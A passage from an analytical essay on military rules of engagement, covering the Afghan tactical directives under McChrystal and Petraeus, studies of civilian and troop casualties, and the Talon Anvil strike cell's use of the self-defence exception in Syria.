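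An estimate would need a record of every refused request, including what happened to the unit afterwards and whether a strike would have hit the right people. The AP repeated the troops' claim that insurgents could fire, put down their weapons and walk free, but added that it was unclear how often this had happened. The complaints also peaked while casualties were rising for other reasons. June 2010 was the deadliest month of the war up to that point for foreign troops, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan war* pointed out that buried or roadside bombs caused most of the casualties, and air power and guns are of little use against them.

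The soldiers' testimony is much better evidence of how officers applied the limit than of what would have happened if headquarters had approved a strike, because soldiers know what their own commanders forbade them to do.

### Restrictions from below

Several reports describe restrictions that went well beyond anything in the public directive. *Stars and Stripes* mentioned a unit commander who had reportedly forbidden his soldiers to chamber a round on patrol, so they would have to load their rifles before firing. It also noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had found commanders in one region who thought the number of standing walls or the state of the roof determined whether they could bomb a building. The *Christian Science Monitor* repeated a complaint from a soldier's email, first published by the columnist George Will. The soldier said an officer had refused to let him fire an illumination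 round, a flare that drifts down on a small parachute, at Taliban fighters who were mortaring his position at night. The officer feared collateral damage, though the flare could cause it only by landing on someone. The Pulitzer Center article adds that officers in some areas regarded night raids as forbidden while units elsewhere carried them out.

These reports are second-hand, and the flare story reached the newspaper through an email and a column, but they share an informative pattern. Although McChrystal had written mainly about bombs and artillery, by the time his guidance reached some patrols it also restricted rifles and flares.

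Officers had a motive for this. According to the AP, they feared for their careers if they mistakenly called in a strike that killed civilians. In May 2010 McChrystal reprimanded four officers over an air strike that February, in which US forces had mistaken civilians for a Taliban convoy and killed 23 of them. The investigation found that the officers had broken the rules, but every other officer could also see from the reprimands which mistake to avoid. Three officers received reprimands for providing too little support at Ganjgal, but that was after an ambush that killed five Americans in front of a reporter, and an officer who refused a flare ran no comparable risk.

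The number of directives made matters worse. When McChrystal later restricted night raids, ISAF, the NATO-led force he commanded, had to modify the tactical directive and two others, on driving and medical facilities. The full versions were all classified. A captain who was unsure how the directives fitted together could protect himself by forbidding more than they did.

### The August 2010 revision

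President Obama replaced McChrystal with Petraeus in June 2010, after a magazine published disparaging remarks by McChrystal and his staff about the administration. Senators raised the troops' complaints at Petraeus's confirmation hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of General David H. Petraeus* (2010). Jim Webb, who had led a rifle platoon and a company in an earlier war, said that nothing justified putting soldiers unreasonably at risk by preventing them from protecting themselves. Roger Wicker objected to endangering troops in the hope of winning hearts and minds.

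Petraeus told them, as he would again after his review, that the rules were sound but some leaders were adding checks of their own. He gave the example of a unit taking fire from a house without knowing who is inside. If the unit is not pinned down, it may do better to break contact and watch the house. If it is in a tough spot, he said, its commanders have a moral duty to use everything they have to get it out.

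Petraeus had a stake in defending the directive. As head of Central Command he had been McChrystal's superior and had been involved in approving it, and blaming subordinate commanders spared the policy from criticism. He also offered this diagnosis before he had taken command and carried out his review. Jack Keane, a retired general close to Petraeus, voiced a similar suspicion to The Washington Times (2010), saying that troops sometimes made the rules more restrictive in practice than their authors intended. The press reports of unloaded rifles and wall-counting are better evidence for the diagnosis, because they came from people with no stake in defending the directive.

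Petraeus issued his own directive on 1 August 2010, and ISAF (2010) published extracts three days later. The directive banned added restrictions unless he approved them, so officers needed permission to tighten the limit as well as to loosen it.

The ban was easier to enforce against written orders than against cautious decisions. The same directive required the commander approving a strike to determine first that no civilians were present. An officer who feared for his career could no longer forbid all strikes on damaged buildings, but he could still decline each request by saying he was not sure the building was free of civilians. Petraeus, who made the change, wrote with Kolenda in 2016 that it "went well", but they did not say how many restrictions units withdrew.

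### Looser or tighter?

Journalists disagreed about whether Petraeus had loosened or tightened the rules. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that he appeared to relax them slightly, because the extracts put more weight on the use of lethal force. Time (2010) reported that he had tightened them, reportedly extending the ban on air strikes and artillery from village compounds to all types of buildings, and to tree lines and hillsides where it was difficult to tell who was on the ground. Stars and Stripes found that the directive was mostly repetition and that the ban on added restrictions was the only clearly new element. Tad Oelstrom, a retired Air Force general at Harvard, told RFE/RL that he saw "very little difference" from McChrystal's approach. ISAF described the directive as a refinement.

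The released wording settles part of the dispute, because it shows that, on paper, Petraeus's rule on strikes applied to more places than McChrystal's. McChrystal's strictest public clause applied to residential compounds, while the equivalent clause in Petraeus's directive names no type of place. It required the approving commander to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not assess the risk, he could strike only under two conditions, which are classified but concern the danger to ISAF and Afghan forces. The public extracts do not mention tree lines or hillsides, but they are consistent with Time's report.

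The self-defence note barely changed, and Petraeus wrote that it worked as it had in the previous version. He added that nothing in the directive was meant to hinder an individual's right to self-defence. This only restated an existing right, though it may have mattered to soldiers who hesitated as Longcore's comrades had.

Petraeus clarified that it was irrelevant whether a building had already been hit or looked uninhabitable, since the only question was whether civilians might be inside. Commanders no longer had to assess how damaged a building was, but those who had assumed ruins were empty now had to check for civilians.

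Both versions left out the conditions that would decide many actual cases. ISAF's summary of the new directive also differs from the extracts printed beneath it. In the extracts, the two conditions apply when a commander cannot tell whether civilians are present. In the summary, the exception for troops' safety applies to the whole duty to avoid harming civilians, which could include cases where the commander knows they are present.

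Both accounts can be right, because troops had been operating under different limits. The August 2010 ban on added restrictions should have given some freedom to a platoon whose commander had forbidden chambered rounds, but it did little for a platoon whose commander had applied McChrystal's text as written. If Time's report was accurate, the second platoon also lost the option of calling a strike on a tree line when it could not tell who was there.

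## What the casualty records show about the Afghan restrictions

Casualty records might show whether McChrystal's directive reduced civilian deaths and whether it led to more deaths among soldiers. Soldiers' accounts cannot establish how many lives it saved or lost.

McChrystal argued for restraint in the expectation that fewer civilian deaths would mean less danger for his troops. Different researchers have counted civilian casualties, the attacks that followed them, and the troops' own losses, but none of them traced whether refusing an air strike led to a particular soldier's survival or death.

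### Did civilian deaths fall?

Three analyses found that ISAF harmed fewer civilians as the war went on. In their 2016 article, reprinted by the ICRC, Petraeus and Kolenda report that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41% from 2010 to 2012. Kolenda's *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (2016) reports that civilian deaths caused by ISAF had fallen by 69% by 2012. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) analysed ISAF data for 2010 to 2013 and also found an overall fall, although the pattern differed between air power and ground operations.

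Kolenda does not give the starting year for the 69% fall. It is probably 2008, when 828 deaths were reported, and a 69% fall from that would leave about 257. That was the worst year on record, which would make the fall look larger. The 828 probably also includes deaths caused by Afghan government forces, so comparing it with a 2012 figure for foreign troops alone would exaggerate the fall. The 41% fall avoids both problems, but it is measured from 2010, after McChrystal had issued his directive, so it covers the period when Petraeus and his successors kept and refined the restrictions.

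Civilians may also have been safer because there was less fighting. The UN linked a 12% fall in all civilian deaths in 2012 to reduced ground combat, fewer NATO air strikes and fewer suicide attacks. Less combat would have spared civilians under any rules. The drop in air strikes is harder to interpret because the directives aimed to reduce them, so adjusting for the number of strikes removes part of the directives' effect.

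The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), by a Harvard-led team working with military analysts, dealt with some of this by comparing 2009 with 2010 per soldier deployed and per violent incident. But the team finished in July 2010 and described its data as "ranging from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent".

Larry Lewis's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) gives a better reason to credit the restrictions. The review, by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the division of the US Joint Staff that collects lessons from operations, reports that the average number of civilian casualties per air strike incident fell along with the total. Flying fewer strikes would lower the total, but it would not by itself lower the average per incident.

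Lewis also describes how earlier measures, including rules for approving operations in 2005 and tactical directives in 2007 and 2008, failed to stop the incidents that made headlines. After the Farah bombing of May 2009, successive commanders kept stressing the need to reduce civilian casualties, and the US military improved its training before deployment, supplied non-lethal weapons and set up a working group on the issue. ISAF also began to produce reliable counts of civilian casualties that year, the eighth of the war. Written limits had achieved little on their own, so the later fall in casualties probably owes much to these other measures.

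Lewis found that most of the harm came from troops mistaking civilians for fighters, often in self-defence, when they read suspicious behaviour as hostile intent. The directive's restrictions on strikes did little to prevent this because it still allowed self-defence. Training soldiers to wait and look again may have saved more civilians than the clause on residential compounds did. The restrictions and the effort around them very probably reduced the number of civilians foreign forces killed, but no one can say how much of the fall was due to the directive itself.

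### Did attacks follow civilian deaths?

The best evidence for McChrystal's argument that restraint would protect his troops comes from *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It uses ISAF's records from January 2009 to March 2010, which list 4,077 civilians killed or wounded in 2,118 incidents, along with 24,937 violent incidents between ISAF and insurgents. Insurgents caused over 86% of the civilian casualties. The paper counts casualties and attacks for each district in each two-week period and divides both by population.

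Heavy fighting produces both civilian casualties and attacks, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers instead relied on the element of chance in civilian casualties. Whether a stray shell hits an empty house or a full one is largely luck, so two districts with the same level of fighting can have very different civilian casualties. The data support this assumption. The district, the month and recent violence account for about 63% of the variation in attacks, but only about 3% of the variation in ISAF-caused casualties.

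For each quarter of the year, they then grouped districts with a similar ethnic make-up and similar recent histories of violence. Suppose two Pashtun districts both have moderate, steady violence in the autumn of 2009. ISAF wounds a farmer and his son in one of them and nobody in the other. If attacks then rise in the first district but not in the second, the researchers attribute the difference to the incident.

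Attacks rose after ISAF harmed civilians. The effect was about three times as large for the six weeks starting a month later, and it peaked about 14 weeks after the incident. It came almost entirely from Pashtun areas and did not spread to neighbouring districts. Casualties caused by insurgents had no reliable effect.

The authors used this pattern to choose between four explanations:

- Relatives and neighbours might join the insurgency for revenge, which would raise attacks locally and after a delay.
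- Insurgents might use the deaths as propaganda, which would also raise attacks in other districts.
- Angry villagers might stop passing information to ISAF, which would raise attacks within weeks.
- The operation that harmed civilians might also have killed insurgents or destroyed weapons, which would briefly reduce attacks.

Revenge is the only explanation that fits a local, slow and lasting rise in attacks. This supports the earlier deduction that a unit staying in one valley has more reason to hold fire than one passing through. But attacks peak more than three months after an incident, so if a unit about to go home holds fire, its replacement would get most of the benefit.

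One check on the method is whether future casualties predict present attacks. If they do, something else is driving both. In the matched groups, districts where ISAF would soon harm civilians looked no more violent beforehand. But in a separate analysis of roadside bombs, later ISAF-caused casualties did predict current bombings, even after the researchers controlled for recent attacks. Some of the apparent effect on bombings may therefore reflect trends in the fighting that were already under way.

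### One extra attack or six

Accounts of this study disagree about its main result because the result changed between versions. In the July 2010 version, a typical ISAF incident led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The October revision lowered that to one, but its introduction still gives six, which has probably added to the confusion. The figure Stars and Stripes reported in August 2010 matches the July version. A typical incident involved two casualties, killed or wounded. The estimate to cite is therefore one extra attack per incident, which Shortland and colleagues use.

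The revised wording suggests what went wrong. Both versions rest on a coefficient of about 0.03. In July the authors read it as 0.03 extra attacks per 1,000 people for each civilian casualty. With two casualties in a district of 83,000 people, that gives

2 × 0.03 × 83 ≈ 5

or nearly six if the unrounded coefficient was close to 0.035. But the researchers had measured casualties per 1,000 people too, so the population cancels out. A direct reading of the revised coefficient gives 2 × 0.031, or about 0.06 extra attacks per two-week period, and about 0.2 over six weeks. That is well below the one attack the authors report. Their separate estimate for roadside bombs is similar, at about one extra bomb attack in two months for every ten casualties.

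The size of the effect matters as much as its direction, because it determines how much risk restraint justifies. Suppose that one attack in 50 kills a soldier. Avoiding a typical incident then saves 0.12 soldiers' lives over six weeks on the July figure, and 0.02 on the October figure. If holding fire gives the unit a 5% chance of losing a soldier, restraint saves lives overall on the July figure and loses them on the October figure. Counting the later months would raise the benefit, while counting strikes that would have harmed nobody would lower it.

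Felter and Shapiro, who helped write the paper, later argued for restraint in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017), but said it was unclear how much risk to their own troops commanders must accept to limit harm to civilians. The military benefit is only part of the case for restraint, since civilians' lives count whether or not their relatives retaliate.

### No lasting effect in Iraq

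Condra and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from Iraq, from February 2004 to December 2008, and found no lasting rise in attacks after coalition forces killed civilians. A week-by-week analysis by two of them had found a brief rise. In an average Sunni district, an incident that killed two civilians led to about 0.63 extra attacks in the following week. Insurgent attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians.

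The paper attributes the difference to what each insurgency lacked. In Iraq's cities, with many foreign troops nearby, insurgents depended on their neighbours not to report them. When coalition forces killed civilians, neighbours reported less, but the effect soon wore off. In rural Afghanistan, where ISAF had fewer troops relative to the population, insurgents were short of fighters, and civilian killings brought them recruits.

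This explanation is plausible, but it was devised to fit two cases. The Iraqi civilian counts came mainly from press reports, and the matched comparison for coalition-caused deaths worked poorly because the districts being compared already differed before the incidents. The Iraqi result is therefore weak evidence that civilian deaths had no lasting effect there, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the Afghan estimate holds in other wars. A commander who tightens a limit to protect his troops in another war may get a smaller benefit, or none.

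### Did restraint cost soldiers' lives?

Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis concluded that the effort to protect civilians had "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties". Lewis called it a win-win. His review summarises earlier work and gives the conclusion without the supporting figures. He had also worked on the 2010 study, which Petraeus and McChrystal sponsored, so he was not a complete outsider. But his review does criticise the military, listing failed directives and lessons that commanders did not pass on from one war to the next.

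Kolenda reports that US deaths in ground engagements, per deployed soldier, were 26% lower in 2011 than in 2010, and 22% lower in 2012. His article with Petraeus describes the 22% as a fall in "losses" and omits "per deployed soldier". He also reports that the normalised rate of troop deaths in ground engagements was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first tactical directive. He argues that if protecting civilians had been killing soldiers, deaths in firefights should have shown a sustained increase, because that is when troops call for air strikes and artillery.

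Comparing 2006 with 2012 is a fair test for a large, permanent rise in casualties, but a poor one for the harm that troops complained about in 2009 and 2010, because it leaves out those years. If the rate was 100 in 2006 and 93 in 2012, it fell 7% whether it was 90 or 160 in 2010. Kolenda acknowledges a significant spike that began in 2009. He thinks it most likely happened because newly arrived US troops were fighting their way into Taliban strongholds in Wardak, Helmand and Kandahar.

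He may well be right about the spike. But if the battle for the strongholds pushed deaths up, its end would have brought them down. The surge would then also explain much of the fall after 2010, and we could learn little about the restrictions from the 22%.

The fall in soldiers' deaths after 2010 also fits the troops' account, since it followed Petraeus's ban on added restrictions. John Nagl, a retired officer whom Shortland and colleagues quote, thought McChrystal's guidance had limited air and artillery support even for units under fire, and that Petraeus had "restored firepower to its proper place". If Nagl was right, fewer soldiers may have died because the limits loosened in practice, which would suggest that the earlier limits had led to deaths. Kolenda credits Petraeus's revision with raising the standard of civilian protection, and the statistics are consistent with both views.

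Deaths per soldier deployed can also fall while firefights become deadlier, since most soldiers are not in a firefight on any given day. Suppose a force has 200 firefights a year for every 1,000 soldiers and loses one soldier per 100 firefights, or two per 1,000 soldiers. The next year it has 100 firefights per 1,000 soldiers and loses 1.5 soldiers per 100 firefights, or 1.5 per 1,000 soldiers. Deaths per soldier have fallen by 25%, but deaths per firefight have risen by 50%. A soldier who complains that he cannot get an air strike is talking about the danger in each firefight.

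Deaths per firefight would not be enough either. If restraint prevents revenge attacks, the directive reduces the number of firefights, and a rate per firefight does not measure that benefit. An analyst needs both measures, but the published figures for US troops include only the rate per soldier.

A small increase in deaths from the restrictions could also go unnoticed in the totals. If 300 soldiers died in firefights in a year, 15 of them because strikes were refused, the refusals would account for 5% of the deaths. Kolenda's rate changed by 26% in a single year, so a 5% effect would not be visible in annual figures.

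Petraeus commanded the force for part of this period, and Kolenda advised three ISAF commanders and helped draft the civilian-protection reforms. Their involvement does not make the numbers wrong, and Kolenda took his troop figures from the Brookings Institution's public index, where others can check them. But they chose which years to compare, and 2010 is a convenient starting point for showing a decline in soldiers' deaths. The figures make it unlikely that the restrictions caused a large and lasting rise in soldiers' deaths, but they do not show whether more soldiers died because of the restrictions in the first year, when officers were adding the most restrictions.

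### The missing comparison group

The effect of McChrystal's directive is hard to estimate because it applied to the whole force at once. No similar units fought the same war without it, so every estimate has to compare one year with another, and much more than the rules changed between years.

Condra and colleagues' method cannot fill the gap, even though their data start six months before the directive. To isolate local incidents, their regressions remove anything that affects all districts in the same month, including the directive. They estimated what happens after ISAF harms civilians, not what happens after a general restricts air strikes. Their outcome was also the number of attacks, and the Iraqi records they used contained no information on coalition casualties.

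The directive had no comparison group, but the officers who added their own restrictions may have created one. Until the August 2010 ban on added restrictions, some units operated under McChrystal's text alone and others under much tighter local rules. Suppose units with added restrictions lost 12 soldiers per 1,000 firefights before the ban and eight after it, while units without them went from ten to eight. Both groups improved, perhaps because the fighting eased, but the first improved by two more, so lifting the added restrictions would have saved about two soldiers per 1,000 firefights. The same comparison for civilian casualties would show how much the added restrictions had protected civilians.

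This would require each unit's dated orders and a log of its firefights with casualties on all sides. The analyst would also have to check that the two groups had similar casualty trends before the ban, because officers did not add restrictions at random. Those working among crowded villages may have been the most cautious, and their troops may have faced a different kind of fighting.

Another comparison could use requests for air support, because officers on different shifts in the same headquarters probably differed in how readily they approved strikes. A platoon cannot choose who is on duty when it comes under fire, so it is partly luck whether its request reaches a strict officer or a lenient one. If platoons whose requests reached strict officers lost more soldiers, the refusals probably caused some of the difference. Any estimate needs a record of refused requests, and this one would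 also need the approved requests, with the time of each request and the name of the officer who decided it. It would be harder to learn whether a refused strike would have killed civilians, because troops may have had no reason to go and look.

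## How a US strike cell in Syria used the self-defence exception

Soldiers in Afghanistan complained that headquarters refused them air strikes. According to the New York Times, a secret US unit in the later war against Islamic State (ISIS) got around slow approvals by reporting nearly every strike as self-defence. The unit, Talon Anvil, was a strike cell, a small operations centre that watches the battlefield through drone cameras and directs aircraft to targets.

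The Times account, published in December 2021, draws on people who served in the cell or worked with it. From 2014 to 2019, commandos from the Army's Delta Force worked around the clock in three shifts, choosing targets from drone footage and tips from Kurdish and Syrian allies. The cell at times had fewer than 20 members. But according to a Times passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Stomach-Wrenching Report Reveals Secret US Strike Command's High Civilian Death Toll* (2021), it played an outsized role in a campaign of 112,000 bombs and missiles. Its records are secret, so outsiders cannot count its strikes or check how it classified them.

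### Slow and fast routes to a strike

Azmat Khan described the ordinary checks in another Times investigation, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. Before a "deliberate" strike, one planned in advance, analysts often filmed the target for weeks or months to learn who used it. They then ran a computer estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill or injure, based on factors such as the population density, the weapon and the type of building. The approving officer needed reasonable certainty that the target served the enemy, and had to reject the strike if the expected civilian casualties were out of proportion to the military gain or exceeded a set number. The last step was a legal review.

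A "dynamic" strike happened within minutes or hours of someone spotting the target. The officer had to answer the same questions, but if friendly forces were in danger, the cell might answer them from a brief look at a video feed. Khan reports that dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of strikes in the campaign, and that deliberate strikes became rarer over time.

The self-defence exception let troops in life-threatening situations bypass the cell's lawyers and analysts and call in aircraft directly, according to the Times. The US standing rules also let forces defend designated partners, a right known as collective self-defence. This greatly extended the exception in Syria, where Americans mostly advised and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance, did most of the ground fighting. A threat to an SDF unit could justify a self-defence strike even if no American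 was nearby.

### What the Times reported

Because US forces were struggling to attack ISIS at an effective pace, General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the offensive in 2016 and 2017, let lower-ranking personnel approve strikes. Quay, summarising the Times article for The Week, writes that at Talon Anvil this authority went to the highest-ranking Delta Force enlisted soldier on duty, often a sergeant first class. According to the Times, these sergeants were elite commandos with little experience of running a strike cell.

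Offensive strikes still had to pass rigorous vetting. The cell began to avoid this by labelling its strikes defensive, even when the targets were miles from any fighting. The label let it move quickly with little second-guessing. The Times reported that in some cases the cell could attack something as ordinary as a car driving far from friendly forces.

The New Arab's *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq* (2021) describes a strike on the farming town of Karama, based on an Air Force officer's account to the Times. A Talon Anvil operator wrote in a chat with Air Force intelligence staff that all civilians had fled and that anyone left was an enemy fighter. He asked them to "find lots of targets" because the cell wanted to use up all the drone's weapons. He then ordered a strike on a building and called it self-defence. The officer watched civilians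 stagger out of the partly collapsed building, some missing limbs, before the operator struck again. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, estimated that between seven and 14 residents died that day, including six children. The military's public casualty reports do not include these deaths.

If the officer's account is accurate, the operator decided that everyone in the town was a fighter before anyone had looked at what they were doing. He then called the strike self-defence, which let him skip the checks most likely to prove him wrong.

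Quay writes that senior CIA and Air Force intelligence officers grew sceptical of the cell's methods as civilian deaths mounted. According to Democracy Now! (2021), partners in the military and the CIA complained up the chain of command, but their superiors ignored them. Those superiors wanted more strikes, which may explain this. Some of the Times's sources accused operators of turning drone cameras away just before missiles hit to avoid recording the harm. Townsend attributed the civilian casualties to the "misfortunes of war" and denied that he or his troops had been reckless.

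The critics had access to the cell's chats and video, so they are better placed than most outsiders to judge its strikes. But many of them are anonymous, and readers cannot find out what share of the strikes they saw.

### What the tenfold estimate compares

Larry Lewis, who had reviewed civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the Joint Staff, told the Times of a civilian casualty rate ten times that of the operations he had tracked there. Common Dreams and Quay both report this as the cell's rate, while The New Arab applies it to operations against ISIS in Syria generally. The narrower reading is more likely, since two of the three summaries agree on it, but none explains whether the rate is per strike, per bomb or per mission.

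On either reading, Lewis compared two wars rather than two ways of approving a strike. Many of the battles against ISIS were in towns and cities, while much of the Afghan war was rural. If bombing a crowded town were four times as dangerous to civilians as bombing the Afghan countryside, whoever ordered the strike, that would leave a factor of 2.5 for everything else, including poor information from allies, careless operators and the use of the self-defence label. His Afghan baseline also includes fast decisions, because troops there often harmed civilians in mistaken self-defence. A better test of the label would compare self-defence strikes with vetted strikes in the same towns during the same months.

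A RAND study for the Defense Department, reported in CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*, links self-defence strikes to civilian harm without relying on the Times's witnesses. It examined the battle for Raqqa, which the coalition and the SDF fought from June to October 2017. The coalition kept most of its own ground troops out of the battle, so it lacked reliable information about who was in the buildings. It still carried out self-defence strikes for the SDF on a compressed timeline, and RAND concluded that this had increased the risk to civilians.

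RAND studied the coalition as a whole, so its conclusion suggests that the problem went beyond one cell. Katharine Hall, a politics lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, goes further, arguing that Talon Anvil was less a rogue unit than a typical example of how the US has used air power in the war on terror. Her evidence about the cell comes from the press reports, so she cannot independently confirm them.

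Khan found that strikes planned well in advance also frequently killed civilians, for instance when families stayed indoors, out of view of drone cameras. Sending every strike through full vetting would therefore have saved fewer people than the official description of the checks suggests.

### The Lieber Institute's reply

*U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), an essay by Wes Bryant published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, is a direct reply to the Times. Bryant is a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed strikes and co-wrote a book on strike cells. He does not claim to have served in Talon Anvil.

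Bryant disputes the Times's claim that low-ranking commandos ran the strikes without oversight. He writes that every US strike cell has worked under a senior commander, that a designated officer either approves each strike or delegates the decision to a subordinate commander, and that enlisted soldiers have never had final authority. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement if an officer formally held the authority and a sergeant exercised it during the shift.

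He cites a 2018 Pentagon review to show that delegation did no harm. The review found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". But Lewis co-wrote that review, and Khan reports that the Pentagon left out his analysis. The finding also covers only direct effects, and delegation could have increased casualties indirectly by letting a cell classify its own strikes.

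Bryant corrects the Times, tracing the exception mainly to the US standing rules rather than the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon could therefore narrow it by rewriting its own rules, without renegotiating a treaty.

He also denies that the cell read the rules too broadly. He argues that no fixed distance makes a hostile force too far away to be a threat. His examples are gun trucks closing in on friendly troops from miles away, an artillery piece within range of them, and an enemy commander who is known to have attacked them before and is organising further attacks. The trucks and the artillery are convincing, but the commander is a more difficult case. His job is to organise attacks, so he will nearly always be organising another, and on that reasoning he could be a self-defence target at any time and in any place.

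Bryant responds that a car merely driving down a road would never justify a strike, and that the cell would need vetted intelligence, intercepted communications or live surveillance. That is a fair account of the rules, but the Times's witnesses were describing the cell's conduct.

Bryant's reply leaves several of the newspaper's claims unchallenged. He argues that self-defence strikes can be legitimate, but he does not deny that the cell classed nearly all its strikes that way, and he gives no figure of his own. He does not discuss the Karama strike, the drone cameras, Lewis's estimate, or the complaints from the CIA and Air Force intelligence. He also concedes that without a claim of self-defence, approval could take hours, days or, for high-profile targets, weeks. He says these delays are why the exception has to exist, but they would also give a cell a reason to overuse it.

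Bryant rejects the idea of a cover-up and blames the gap between military and outside casualty counts on enemy disinformation, confusion and unverified reports. Some outside counts probably have these problems, but the Times visited the sites of dozens of strikes, and Khan found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. In the 1,311 assessments the newspaper obtained, military officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. With so few interviews, the assessments would seldom have revealed that a strike was wrongly classed as self-defence.

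### The Baghuz review

The Army closely examined one Talon Anvil strike, on 18 March 2019 near Baghuz, the last pocket of ISIS territory in Syria. The Times had reported that the strike killed as many as 64 civilians, while the military counted four. The U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) found that ISIS had launched a successful counterattack and that the SDF had asked for defensive air support. The US ground commander repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the strike areas, but there were. The review concluded that he had relied on inaccurate data through no fault of his own, and had broken neither the rules of engagement nor the law of war. It also found that several levels of command had mishandled the reporting of the strike, but found no evidence of deliberate concealment.

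CIVIC (2022), a group that works to protect civilians in war, criticised the Pentagon for publishing only a summary of the review. Even if the full review supports every finding, it clears a standard use of the exception, since partner forces were under attack and had asked for help. It does not settle whether the cell was entitled to claim self-defence miles from any fighting, and the general who led the review rejected the Times's allegations only about this one strike.

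The law judges a commander on the information he had at the time, and the route he chooses affects how much information he has. Under the review's legal reasoning, a commander who takes the fast route and strikes on limited information may therefore act lawfully, even though a slower check would have revealed the civilians.

### How "hostile intent" stretches

A unit that has not yet come under attack can claim self-defence only if it sees hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, attributes part of the term's breadth to a 2005 revision of the US standing rules. The revision added a sentence, absent from four earlier versions, under which "imminent" need not mean immediate. The clinic's roughly 50 interviews, mostly about Afghanistan and Iraq, show that interpretations of the revised text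 could vary widely. A Marine lawyer said of hostile intent, "You know it when you see it." An Army lawyer thought the definition of imminence, read literally, "almost goes to infinity".

The rules do not list signs of hostile intent or set a time limit on the threat, so soldiers fill the gaps from experience. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017), a study based on more than 75 interviews about four NATO armies in Afghanistan, gives examples. US soldiers in Helmand shot an unarmed man carrying a yellow plastic can across a river because insurgents made bombs from such cans. He had no bomb parts. On night raids, troops treated running as a tactical manoeuvre and shot people who ran from their homes. A former senior US commander argued that a woman who shone a light on soldiers breaking into her house would be showing hostile intent, because she would be revealing their position to the enemy.

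These soldiers judged people by type, such as someone who carries a yellow can or someone who runs. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, following the Marine lawyer Eric Montalvo, describes this as a shift from targeting people for their conduct to targeting them for their status, meaning whether they look like the enemy. In the message about Karama, staying in the town similarly counted as proof of being a fighter.

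Narrower definitions of an imminent threat were available. NATO's rules describe one as "manifest, instant and overwhelming", and a car miles from friendly troops would hardly meet that standard. The clinic also points to rules that require both the capability and a demonstrated intention to attack. Bryant's gun trucks would meet both requirements, but a car with no sign of a weapon probably would not.

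Narrower definitions of self-defence also endanger soldiers. A British soldier told Gaston that a limited right of self-defence meant a much higher risk of "guys going home in bodybags". The US definition is flexible partly by design, so that troops can respond to threats the drafters could not list in advance.

Interpretation can also tighten without a new definition. Gaston describes a "learning curve" in Afghanistan that curbed some of the overbroad judgements. According to UN figures in the Harvard study, civilian deaths at checkpoints and near convoys fell from 45 in 2010 to 14 in 2012, while the US standing rules stayed the same. The NATO-led force issued new procedures for such encounters in 2012, which probably helped. Deaths rose to 31 in 2013, but Afghan forces caused most of them.

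### Why cases move to the exception

When the ordinary route is slow and the exception is fast, people have a reason to put as many cases as they can under the exception. In an invented example, a target stays in view for an hour on average and is equally likely to disappear at any moment. The cell can strike about 92 targets in 100 if approval takes five minutes, but only about 14 if it takes two hours. An operator who sincerely believes that his targets are dangerous will feel that he is letting 78 of them go because of paperwork.

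The operator also decides whether to label a strike offensive or self-defence. The cell has to ask headquarters before an offensive strike, but a strike labelled as self-defence skips the review that might have questioned the label. Lawyers told Gaston that self-defence incidents were also harder to investigate afterwards, partly because investigators deferred to soldiers' perceptions of the threat.

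An operator could stretch the exception without acting in bad faith. He might first use it for an SDF patrol under fire, then for gun trucks driving towards a patrol, and then for a parked truck that could drive towards one tomorrow. Each case resembles the one before it, and because the definition has no time limit, he never reaches a point where he clearly has to stop.

A high share of self-defence strikes could also have an innocent explanation. During a battle like Raqqa, partner forces were often under fire, so many strikes would have been defensive by any definition. Distance from the fighting is some evidence of relabelling, but Bryant's gun trucks show that it isn't conclusive. The length of time the cell watched a target before striking it would be better evidence, because a cell that watched a house for three hours and then claimed self-defence had time to consult a lawyer.

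If operators can easily move strikes from vetting to the self-defence exception, tightening vetting can increase civilian harm. Suppose a cell carries out 100 strikes. Eighty go through vetting, and 2% of those harm civilians. The other 20 are self-defence strikes, and 10% of those harm civilians. On average, 3.6 of the 100 strikes harm civilians. Headquarters then adds a check that halves the risk of vetted strikes to 1% but slows approval. If operators respond by putting 60 strikes through self-defence, the average rises to 6.4. An increase from 20 to 29 self-defence strikes would be enough to cancel the benefit of the new check.

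The example assumes that a relabelled strike is as dangerous as a real emergency. It may be less dangerous, since the cell is under less pressure, and then the cell would have to relabel more strikes before total harm rose. But if headquarters examined only the strikes it reviewed, it would see the risk fall by half and conclude that the new check had worked.

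## US civilian-protection limits cut from the top in 2025 and 2026

In Afghanistan and Syria, the pressure to loosen limits came mainly from people in or near the fighting. In 2025 it came from the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who cut the military's civilian-protection staff much further than his field commanders advised. Leaked memos, an internal audit and public statements show what officials wanted and why, but they are much weaker evidence of how many civilians died because of the cuts.

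### Hegseth's case against "stupid rules of engagement"

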